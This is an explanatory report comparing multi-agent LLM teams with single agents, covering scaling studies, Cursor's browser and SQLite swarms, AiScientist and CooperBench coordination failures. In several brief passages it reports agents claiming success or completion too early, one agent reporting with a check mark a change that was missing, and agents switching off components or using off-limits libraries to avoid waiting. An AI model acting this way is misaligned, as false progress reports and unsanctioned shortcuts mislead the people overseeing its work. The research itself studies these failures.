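The exact figure is also quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The term that produces the threshold, the −0.236, was only suggestive after correction for the number of hypotheses. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remained significant under the strictest tests, but that result mostly reflects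 the fact that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle," which seems about right.

The full model explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full model is better at ranking arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back from the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that was not used to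 fit it.

### How much errors multiply

The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from records of the runs, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Centralized teams failed 54%.

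The difference between the two arrangements still makes sense, because nothing in an independent team stops a worker's mistake from reaching the final answer, whereas a lead agent can catch some of the contradictions. Independent teams' answers left out a fact the agents had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. After Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measurements, error amplification did not significantly predict performance by itself, but its interaction with the single agent's score did. The better a single agent already was at a task, the more strongly error amplification was associated with worse results.

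### Do stronger models need teams less?

If teams help mainly where a single agent often fails, better models should make them less useful on any given task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found this for a pair of agents in which one plans and the other acts. With weaker models, the pair did modestly better than a single agent, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the difference in accuracy almost disappeared and the single agent cost less. Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp are 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a team, a relative gain of about 3%. This can't be compared directly with the 90.2% gain from the year before, which came from a different test, but it suggests that a team had less room to improve on a single agent.

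*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that teams helped most where the single agent scored lowest, with a correlation of −0.65 across 35 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Some of that correlation would appear by chance, because an unlucky low score for the single agent also makes the team's gain look larger. Yet the four biggest gains, of 37 to 47 points, all came with GPT-5.5, a strong model. On three of those four benchmarks, the single GPT-5.5 agent had answered 89% to 99% of the tasks without looking anything up. Its failure to investigate was therefore a large part of the problem, but forcing the single agent to use its tools, or to make as many calls as the team, closed only 7% to 37% of the gap.

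A strong model may also be better at using a complicated setup. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compared two versions of the software that directs agents. The more structured version improved the strongest models' results, and every decline in quality was among the three smaller models. The experiment did not compare a team with a single agent, so it only shows that stronger models can benefit from more structure. More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

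Larger context windows have probably reduced the need for teams as much as better reasoning has. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated plans of 10 to 100 subtasks and varied how much an agent could hold in context. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.302 higher on quality than a single agent. With 128,000 tokens, the difference was 0.007. But on plans with 100 subtasks, even at the larger limit, a single agent had to compress its notes 240 times on average, and the team scored 0.362 higher. Million-token windows should further increase the task length at which a team starts to beat a single agent. Developers also give stronger models harder and longer tasks, so the share of work that suits a team won't necessarily shrink.

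### ScaleMAS

Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents and doubted that much larger ones would work well. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blames poor scaling on how developers connect the agents, for three reasons. First, each agent, or the lead agent, has to read more as the team grows. Second, useful findings become harder to pick out from a growing mass of work of unknown quality. Third, crashes become more likely with more agents, and in many designs the other agents are waiting for the ones that crash.

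Their system, ScaleMAS, has no lead agent, and its agents can't message each other directly. They all get the same instructions and share a store of short messages that works somewhat like the web. An agent can publish a finding with references to earlier ones, search the store, or open a message by its address. In one example, an agent looking for an unnamed West African pastor publishes a possible match, then checks one of the clues and publishes the result with a reference to the first message. A second agent finds the later message by searching, follows the reference back, and combines both messages with its own work.

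A search returns at most a fixed number of messages. Ten messages at the system's upper length limit of 1,024 tokens come to about 10,000 tokens, whether the team has ten agents or a thousand. Each message also has a weight s, which starts at zero. When a later message refers to it, the weight becomes

s + α(1 − s)

With α = 0.2, for example, the first reference raises the weight to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. All weights shrink a little at every step, so messages gradually lose their weight when nobody builds on them anymore. Search results are ranked by s plus a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words match.

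Using this ranking, ScaleMAS answered 60.0% of questions correctly with eight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test. When Qi and colleagues ranked messages by matching words alone, accuracy fell to 40.8%, no better than with a random order.

At about 20 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored that same 60.0%. Sixteen agents reading one shared document scored 26.0%, and debating teams stayed between 28% and 32% however many tokens they used. On software problems, four ScaleMAS agents solved 80.0%, as many as eight agents working separately, with about half the tokens. On web research, ScaleMAS's lead was smaller with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. Eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8%, eight debating agents 73.0% and four agents working separately 72.0%, with each group using about 3.5 million tokens.

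These comparisons put one team design against another, or against agents working separately. None includes a single agent given the team's whole budget for one long run, so they don't fully show whether a team beats a single agent at the same cost. Part of the benefit also comes from the store's organized notes, which a single agent could use too. With four agents on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy was 38.0% without the store, 46.8% when each agent could read only its own messages, and 55.1% when they could read each other's. About half of the gain therefore came from sharing.

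Qi and colleagues also ran teams of up to 128 agents. On formal proofs in algebra, most of the improvement came by 16 agents, and the success rate then leveled off just below 60%. Larger teams kept improving on a test the researchers built themselves, in which agents look for contradictions planted in software documentation. The share found rose from 29.4% with 16 agents to 50.9% with 128. This task is close to ideal for a large team, since agents can search different files and the scoring does not penalize false reports. Still, the two rival designs found no more than 7% at any team size.

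The extra agents mostly improved accuracy, not speed. On BrowseComp-Plus with the small model, a single agent took 304 turns, while each agent in a team of eight took 205 on average. The team therefore used 5.4 times as many turns in total but finished only about a third sooner, assuming turns take equally long.

### The cheapest team size

In a November 2026 study, Wu and colleagues tested software teams of 1 to 32 agents, using one model, Kimi K2, on eight tasks such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising with team size. A customer who wants one finished program pays for the total, so the smallest setup was the cheapest.

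The initial fall in tokens per agent may partly reflect the workflow's fixed roles, including a product manager and an architect, whose token use is averaged over more agents as the team grows. The study also measured tokens separately from quality, so eight agents may have produced a better program than one. When Wu and colleagues then organized agents around a coordinator with restricted communication, quality and token use were similar to other team designs, but the work took longer.

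### Projects that last weeks

The single agents in Kim and colleagues' experiment averaged about seven turns per task, and the budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens. Splitting that budget among nine agents leaves each with about 530 tokens, or roughly 400 words. A team with so few tokens can easily use most of them on coordination. Carlini's compiler project, by contrast, took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lack tasks with long chains of dependencies over time.

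The theoretical case for a single agent is also weaker on a long project. Tran and Kiela compare an agent that sees everything with a team that sees only messages. But an agent that works for two weeks will fill its context window many times and have to rely on summaries and notes from its earlier sessions, so it loses information much as a team does. Teams also have further problems that short tests barely cover, such as agents editing the same file, or all building on a mistake that one agent made on the first day.

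On a long job, a team and a single agent with the same budget can also take very different amounts of time. A single agent that spent Carlini's whole budget at the pace of one of the 16 instances would need about 32 weeks, while the team needed two. Many customers would prefer the team's compiler even if the single agent's were slightly better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison can hold equal: time, money, total tokens, reasoning tokens, the number of samples and the use of tools. No comparison can hold all six equal, and most of the experiments above ignore time.

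Properly comparing teams with single agents on long projects would be expensive. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks for each configuration on their software benchmark, which still left a typical success rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Twenty projects the size of Carlini's, each done once by a team and once by a single agent, would cost about $800,000.

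## How do large teams divide the work and stay consistent?

Agents in a large team can easily duplicate work, overwrite each other's changes or make decisions that don't fit together. To prevent this, developers usually have a few agents plan and many others carry out narrow tasks, and they keep important decisions in files that every agent can read. Cursor, which sells a coding tool built around AI agents, has published the most detailed account of such a design. Because Cursor is testing its own product, outside assessments of the code deserve extra weight.

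### Equal agents and one shared file

Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how hundreds of agents at Cursor wrote a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives a fuller history of the designs that failed.

Lin started with a single agent, which lost track of the work and kept announcing success far too early. Lin then tried a team of equal agents that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Lin required each agent to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait until that agent unlocked it.

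Twenty agents did the work of two or three. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction h of the time it spends on a task, the team can never do the work of more than 1/h agents. For example, agents that hold the lock for six minutes of every 15-minute task can do the work of at most 2.5 agents, however many there are. Lin's agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, crashed while holding it, or changed the file without taking it, and giving them more instructions did not help.

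Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control, a method from database design. Any agent may read the file at any time, but the system rejects an agent's edit if the file has changed since that agent last read it. Suppose the payroll agent and the tax agent both read version 41, and the payroll agent saves version 42 first. The tax agent then has to read version 42 and try again. With this method, an agent that crashes doesn't block the others.

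This was sturdier, but no agent was responsible for the hard parts of the browser. The agents made small, safe changes instead, and the project went for long periods without progress.

Carlini's 16 agents were also equals, and they built a working compiler, so equality can't be the whole explanation. Each task had its own lock, so an agent blocked only others that wanted the same task. The compiler also had large test suites, and each agent could pick a different failing test, which divided much of the work that a lead agent would otherwise have had to assign.

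When the team moved on to compiling Linux, which is effectively one large test, Carlini had to divide the work another way. A script used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the result failed, the bug had to involve the files the agents' compiler had compiled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

### Planners and workers

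Lin's next design gave agents separate roles. A planner wrote a plan, an executor took charge of it and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved most of the coordination problems, but no cycle could end until its slowest worker finished, and the plan could not adapt to what the workers found.

Lin therefore merged planning into the executor. That agent had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, review and merge the results, and decide when the project was finished. It started doing the workers' jobs itself, stopped assigning tasks and declared the project complete too early.

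The final design was a tree:

1. A root planner is responsible for the whole project. It creates tasks and writes no code.
2. If part of the project is big enough, the planner hands it to a subplanner, which can appoint subplanners of its own.
3. A worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers.
4. When it finishes, the worker sends the planner that requested the task a handoff, which is a note on what it did, what it found and what worries it.
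5. The planner reads the handoff, looks at the latest code and plans further tasks.

Lin also removed two sources of delay. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and combined the other agents' work. At its peak, the team made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the shared code) an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each.

The other was a rule that every commit had to be free of errors. One typing mistake could halt the team, because many agents would drop their own tasks and all try to fix it. Without the rule, the code nearly always contained errors, but Lin found that their number stayed small and steady. The team could fix them in a final pass before a release.

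### The browser

The system ran for close to a week without human intervention. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), based on an interview with Lin, reports that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak, roughly 300 on each machine. Most commits did not conflict because the planners had given the workers separate parts of the browser.

Willison had tried the browser, called FastRender, a few days earlier. The first published code was failing its automated checks and had no build instructions (Willison, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Cursor fixed both problems, and the browser then displayed real pages legibly, with some obvious faults such as unstyled buttons on Google's home page. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

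Some of the gaps came from agents working around each other. One agent switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because others were still writing the part that runs it. Another added an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting. The team also used an existing library for page layout, although Lin had wanted a browser built from scratch. Lin blamed the instructions, which had not specified which libraries were off limits.

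Outsiders who examined the code were less impressed than those who looked at the pages. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems that the company sees. Changes should take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. The architecture scored 2.1 because the components depend heavily on one another. The company sells code analysis, so it also has a product to promote, but it applied the same measures that it uses on human-written systems. A forum commenter, polyglotfacto, wrote that the loop that draws pages "makes zero sense" and does not follow web standards.

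The quantity of code is a poor guide to what the team achieved. Lin reported over a million lines in FastRender, and Software Improvement Group counted over three million. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who directed a single agent for three days and got a 20,000-line browser that displays web pages. This isn't a fair comparison, because a person steered that agent throughout and the two browsers have different features, but most of FastRender's lines were probably unnecessary for what it could do.

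### Why a tree saves context

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a further account of Cursor's teams published by the company in July 2026, Lin argues that single agents drift on long jobs because they must keep the overall goal, their place in the plan and the code they are working on in one context window. In a tree of planners and workers, code never fills up a planner's window, and a worker can use its whole window on one narrow task.

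Suppose 1,000 workers each use 200,000 tokens and send back a 1,000-token handoff. One agent doing all that work would use 200 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 200 times. A single lead agent managing all the workers would receive a million tokens of handoffs, which would fill its window once. If the lead agent instead had ten subplanners, each of those had ten more, and each of the lowest planners had ten workers, no planner would have to read more than about 10,000 tokens of handoffs per round.

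But information gets lost as it moves up the tree. If a worker notices that the ledger rounds tax incorrectly, two planners have to pass this on before it reaches the root planner.

Lin suspects that Cursor's teams scale more because of this saving in context than because agents work in parallel, but did not test the two separately. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) offer some independent support in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. They periodically restarted a single agent working on hard programming tasks, clearing its conversation but keeping its code. On all three tasks, with two generations of OpenAI's models, the restarted agent made faster early progress than one that kept its conversation.

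A single agent can therefore get some of the benefit of a tree by occasionally starting afresh. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly chosen tasks, an agent allowed to use parallel helpers passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than an agent working alone, and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much.

### Rebuilding SQLite

For the second project, Lin asked the agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the programming language Rust. At 400 words a page, the manual would take up nearly half of a million-token context window. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet. Lin graded the result on millions of database queries with known answers, from a test suite the agents did not know about.

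Lin ran an old and a new version of the harness with the same models for four hours. The new version did better with each of four combinations of models, scoring 73% to 85% at the cutoff, while the old one scored 11% to 77%. All four runs of the new version later reached 100%.

A perfect score means the database gives correct answers to those queries. According to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), a commentary on the project, the tests don't cover crash recovery, complex concurrent use or the interface through which other programs normally call SQLite. The version of the code that Cursor published lacks that interface, as well as the file locks that would let separate programs share a database safely.

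The comparison is good evidence that the new harness beats the old one on this job, though Lin picked a job the old one had struggled with. It is weaker evidence of what agents can build from a manual alone, because the models had very likely seen SQLite's public source code in training. It doesn't show that a team beats a single agent, because Lin reported no score for a single agent.

### Failures and remedies

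The new harness has a fix for each of the main problems Lin saw in earlier runs. Several of these fixes depend on the version control system, the software that stores and combines the agents' changes. Cursor wrote its own because Git, the standard system, could not keep up with hundreds of agents.

Duplicate designs arise when two planners don't know about each other and both build the same thing. In the accounting program, the payroll and tax planners might each write their own code for storing money. To prevent this, Lin instructed planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating and to ensure that no two subplanners decide the same question.

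Planners that know about each other can also disagree about the design and undo each other's changes to the same files. Software for merging files can't settle a design conflict. Lin has the agents record their decisions in shared documents, and any code that relies on a decision must cite its document. If two documents contradict each other, a separate agent reconciles them. The compiler checks the references, which helps the new decision reach all the code that relied on either version.

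Merge conflicts occur when two agents change the same lines and the version control system cannot determine which change to keep. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve these conflicts themselves, but by July that view had changed because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. A neutral agent now merges the two changes. Unlike the integrator that Lin had removed, it handles only these conflicts, so the rest of the work does not have to wait for it.

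Some files grow too large and cause further conflicts because many agents each add a little and none is responsible for the total. A worker can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up. Lyu and colleagues observed that teams write more modular code than single agents, with more files and shorter functions. On one task, a single agent put nearly everything in one file, and the team did clearly better at equal cost. They also found that splitting code into modules can break it where the modules depend closely on one another.

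Agents are also reluctant to change core code, which Lin attributes to their experience working in existing projects with people watching. If the ledger cannot handle refunds, for instance, ten agents might each write a workaround instead of fixing it. The new harness lets an agent make a focused change outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits an error finds the comment and updates its own part.

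Finally, small errors accumulate over a long run, and other work comes to depend on them. Lin added reviewers that see different things. One might read everything the worker did, another only the result, and a third only the code as a whole. Some also run on different models. This variety matters a lot because it makes the reviewers less likely to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, about 6% get past all three, compared with 40% if they all miss the same ones.

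Lin believes review contributed a great deal to the quality of the runs. Lyu and colleagues found that extra checking can account for much of a team's advantage. On one hard task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. A single agent reached 75% when told, in one sentence, to test the original program thoroughly first and check its own work against the results. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that sentence, and adding helpers raised the score by only two percentage points.

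### What the repairs achieved

The table compares the two versions of Cursor's harness. The first four rows come from runs with the model Grok 4.5 in every role. Lin paused the old version's run just before two hours because it was out of control.

| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
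| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 (97% of tests passed) | 4,645 (100% passed) |

Much of the huge fall in conflicts comes from the fall in commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, so it could have had up to one conflict for every two commits. The main improvement may be that agents stopped making thousands of pointless changes. Lin also says the new system peaks at around 1,000 commits per second, but this run averaged roughly one every seven seconds.

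The drop from 64,305 lines to 9,908 is more impressive, because both programs passed every test. But Lin doesn't define "engine code." *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* counts about 200,000 lines and 5,650 tests in the published code, which comes from a different run using only Opus 4.8. Lin writes that this code looks great at first glance but that Cursor has not analyzed it in depth.

All the remedies were introduced at once, so it's unclear which ones mattered. Either splitting up large files or giving the planners clearer instructions might have prevented most of the conflicts by itself. Testing this would require removing the remedies one at a time.

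### One model or several

Planning takes few tokens and execution takes many, so a team can save money by using an expensive model only for the planning. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every SQLite run, and over 90% in most. Lin gives a breakdown for the most expensive and the cheapest of the runs:

| Models | Workers | Everything else, mainly planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $9,373 | $1,192 | $10,565 |
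| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $411 | $928 | $1,339 |

About 97% of the difference comes from the workers. Lin's explanation is that a project needs the best available model only for a few steps, such as dividing up the work and choosing the design, and that a cheaper model can then follow detailed instructions. Both runs eventually passed all the tests.

The low figure partly reflects Cursor's own pricing, since Composer 2.5 is Cursor's model. Lin also describes only one run of each combination with the new harness, and the total cost can vary for reasons other than the price per token. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens to plan that its planning cost slightly less. The workers in that run then used several times as many tokens, and the total cost was substantially higher. The shorter plan may have left the workers more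 to figure out, but the difference could also be chance.

Swapping models isn't always simple either. Lin wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it took the instructions more literally than other models and fell into runaway spirals, and there was no time to rewrite the instructions. In the browser project, the general model GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically for coding.

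### Records that outlast the agents

Cursor's newer agent teams keep a folder called the Field Guide to pass on what they learn to later instances. The harness shows the folder's index to every agent at the start. The agents decide what goes into the folder, and Lin limits only its length. The most useful entries describe things that surprised an agent, since a new instance will already know the rest from training. Lin calls the results promising but gives no measurements.

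*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests another system, AiScientist, built to carry out machine-learning projects of up to 24 hours, such as reproducing the experiments in a published paper. In one project, it ran 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours to improve a program that detects insults.

A lead agent directs specialists that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. The lead agent sees only short summaries and a map of the project's files. The details stay in the files, an arrangement that Chen and colleagues call "thin control over thick state." When the lead agent gives a specialist a directive d, the exchange is

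(s, ΔW) = specialist(d, m; W)

where W is the set of project files and m is the map. The specialist reads whichever files it needs, returns a brief summary s to the lead agent and makes changes ΔW to the files. If an experiment fails at noon, the lead agent might learn only that accuracy was too low, but the coding specialist can open the full record an hour later and see which settings caused it.

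The files follow three different rules. Agents can add to logs of experiments and failures but never alter earlier entries. Each plan or analysis has one current version, and the system keeps the older ones. Agents can overwrite short-lived notes on what is happening now. Without such rules, an agent tidying up the folder might delete the only record that an approach had already failed.

Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist with and without these records. On PaperBench, which grades attempts to reproduce research papers, the full system scored 33.7% with the model GLM-5, and the best simpler agent scored 22.6%. Removing the records lowered the score by 6.4 points, more than half of that lead. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, removing them lowered the share of medal-winning results from 82% to 50%. Without the records, the agents still submitted valid entries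 and won about as many bronze medals, but they won far fewer silvers and golds. Good records therefore seem to matter much more for improving a solution over many rounds than for getting a first version to run.

AiScientist cost $12.20 per paper, compared with $4.90 for the best simpler agent, so some of AiScientist's overall lead could come from spending more. But another simple agent, which worked in many more rounds, cost $54.90 and scored no better than the $4.90 one.

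### How much structure a team needs

These teams differ in who divides up the work and how the agents share what they learn.

| Team | Who divides the work | How information travels | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's compiler | Agents claim tasks themselves | Code, lock files and progress notes | Mostly the same, with a few specialists |
| Cursor's browser | A tree of planners | Code, and handoffs to the planner | Planners and workers |
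| Cursor's SQLite | A tree of planners | Also design documents and the Field Guide | Also reviewers and merging agents |
| AiScientist | One lead agent | Project files and short summaries | Fixed specialists |

Hierarchy seems most useful when nothing else divides the work. Carlini's agents did not need a lead agent while they had hundreds of separate failing tests, and ScaleMAS's equal agents could divide a search among themselves because they shared a searchable store of findings. Lin's equal agents were building a browser, which starts as one vague goal, and they never took on the hardest parts.

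All four teams rely more on shared files than on conversation between agents, because an instance started later can still read a file but won't have received earlier messages. Messages are better for telling a planner about something it wouldn't have looked for, which is why Cursor's workers send handoffs as well as code. If a shared file contains a mistake, every agent that reads it may build on that mistake.

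The main evidence for narrow roles is Lin's executor, which failed when it had to plan, manage and code at once. Lin observed this with early 2026 models, and the same agent might cope better today. A team with defined roles can also vary in size. In Cursor's tree, a planner adds subplanners only where a part of the project turns out to be large, while AiScientist always has the same layers. Lyu and colleagues went further and let the main agent decide whether to use helpers at all.

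## Why do capable agents cooperate badly?

Two agents that could each do half of a job often fail when they do the halves at the same time, because each misunderstands what the other is doing. In the main test, pairs of 2025 models that could only send each other messages succeeded little more than half as often as one agent doing both halves. A 2026 model did about as badly under the same restriction but much better when the agents could see each other's code. Pairs of human programmers mostly succeed with messages alone. Agents therefore seem to lack a skill that people have, though better working arrangements can make up for much of this lack.

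### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave coding agents 652 tasks, each with two features to add to an existing program, one for each agent. The features are small, changing about 52 lines on average. By a model's estimate, half of them would take a programmer between 15 minutes and an hour.

The researchers wrote 199 features for 12 open-source projects, with tests for each, and grouped them into pools that start from the same version of the code. Every pair of features in a pool is a task. For each pool, they also wrote one solution that contains all the features and passes all the tests, which shows that the features are compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents need to coordinate.

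A run has four steps:

1. Each agent receives a description of its own feature only. It works in a separate copy of the program and can't see its partner's copy.
2. The agents work at the same time and may take up to 100 actions each. Either can send a message at any point, and the other sees it at its next step.
3. Software merges the two sets of changes. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce a working program, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then a small model trained to fix trivial conflicts.
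4. The merged program has to pass the tests for both features.

For comparison, a single agent implements both features by itself.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

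Khatua and colleagues summarize the first two rows as a 25% success rate, around half that of a single agent. But their abstract reports an average drop of 30% across all difficulty levels. That is hard to reconcile with their counts, in which pairs had 46% fewer successes than single agents across the five models.

On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would happen even without coordination problems if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. If features succeeded or failed independently, a 68.6% success rate with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. Coordination problems probably account for the rest of the drop.

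### Why messages did not help

Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 27.9% of the time whether or not they could message each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with messaging, even though the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it.

The messages did prevent merge conflicts. When Khatua and colleagues counted only ordinary merges, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. After the later merging steps, pairs with and without messages both succeeded 27.9% of the time. Apparently, simple software could have fixed most of the conflicts that the agents avoided by talking.

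The software couldn't fix disagreements about how the program should behave. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items in a list, such as users by city. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers and who would edit what. The first agent made the function ignore capitalization by default. The second added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, and reported the opposite default. Neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the task failed.

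Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at spatial coordination (agreeing on where each will edit) but neglect semantic coordination (agreeing on how the code should behave). However, the agents had instructions to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line numbers and coordinate "line-by-line," and none to agree on defaults. The researchers report that improving the prompt helped only marginally, but the changes they describe mostly aimed to avoid overlapping edits. So the experiment doesn't show how well the agents would have done if told to agree on the code's behavior first.

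### Broken promises and wrong expectations

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each one a main cause. In 42%, the cause was a wrong expectation, where an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the other 26%, communication broke down, for example when one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. With only 50 runs, the true share of wrong expectations could be from about 29% to 56%, so the ranking of the causes is uncertain.

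One broken promise involved two new settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, that belonged in the same few lines of code. Agent A offered to add both, which was a sensible way to avoid a conflict, and later reported with a check mark that it had done so. The merged program contained only `fallback_processor`, and the tests crashed when they tried to use `max_batch_size`. Agent B could not open A's copy of the program, so it had to rely on A's report. The merge might have removed the line, but B could not have found that out either. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the actual line of code into the message, which would at least give the partner something to check.

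In another run, agent A was writing a rule to recognize a type of ID code enclosed in curly braces. It warned B not to add the same section, but B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's part. The merged program kept B's version, which left out the braces, and A's tests failed. The agents' fluent messages often hid such coordination problems. Stanford HAI quotes Zhu as surprised by these exchanges, having expected agents that could "speak English" to coordinate closely.

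Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy has to rely on what its partner says without being able to check it. This might explain why agents ignore each other's plans. It fits the `max_batch_size` case less well, because the partner there was too trusting.

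### Fourteen types of failure

CooperBench covers one kind of team on one kind of task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) covers more, and other researchers now use its list of 14 failure types, called MAST, to label their own agents' mistakes. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the underlying data are 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The types fall into three groups:

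| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores what another agent told it or fails to ask for clarification |
| Checking the work | The team stops too early or accepts a wrong result |

Cemri and colleagues derived the failure types from records of failed runs, not from a theory of teamwork. Khatua and colleagues describe their method as similar. They read runs, proposed categories, and revised the definitions until the readers agreed, then calibrated a language model to label the remaining runs.

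For the MAST labels, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model agreed with experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the 94% agreement and the kappa of 0.77 come from the same labels, chance agreement was about 74%, presumably because most failure types are absent from most runs. This makes the 94% less impressive, though a kappa of 0.77 is still fairly good. People find it harder to agree on the main cause of a failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose the main cause from categories adapted from MAST, and their kappa was 0.62.

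Misalignment between agents was a major group of failures in Cemri and colleagues' data, but how common each group is depends a lot on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that several types of misalignment can occur only when agents communicate, and found misalignment much less prominent on one of its benchmarks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that some types, such as losing the conversation history, occur only when agents share one process, not when each agent keeps its own context.

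Errors that are common in failed runs don't necessarily cause the failures, because they may also be common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that agents running GPT-OSS-120B wrongly approved a result in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, so bad checking is a more likely cause of failure for that model.

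Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they write that even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically "if the organization structure is flawed." The labels alone can't establish that conclusion, because they record where a run went wrong but don't show whether a better model would have avoided the mistake.

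### Results with 2026 models

In *docs*, a report from the CooperBench project, ProKil (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in several arrangements on 50 of the tasks. A later report by CooperBench (2026) covers nearly the whole set of tasks.

| Arrangement (GPT-5.5) | 50 tasks | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents, messages only | 26% | Not reported |
| One agent, both features | 48% | 56% |
| Two equal agents, shared code through Git | 56% | 51% |
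| Lead agent and one worker, with a shared task list and folder | 62% | 61% |

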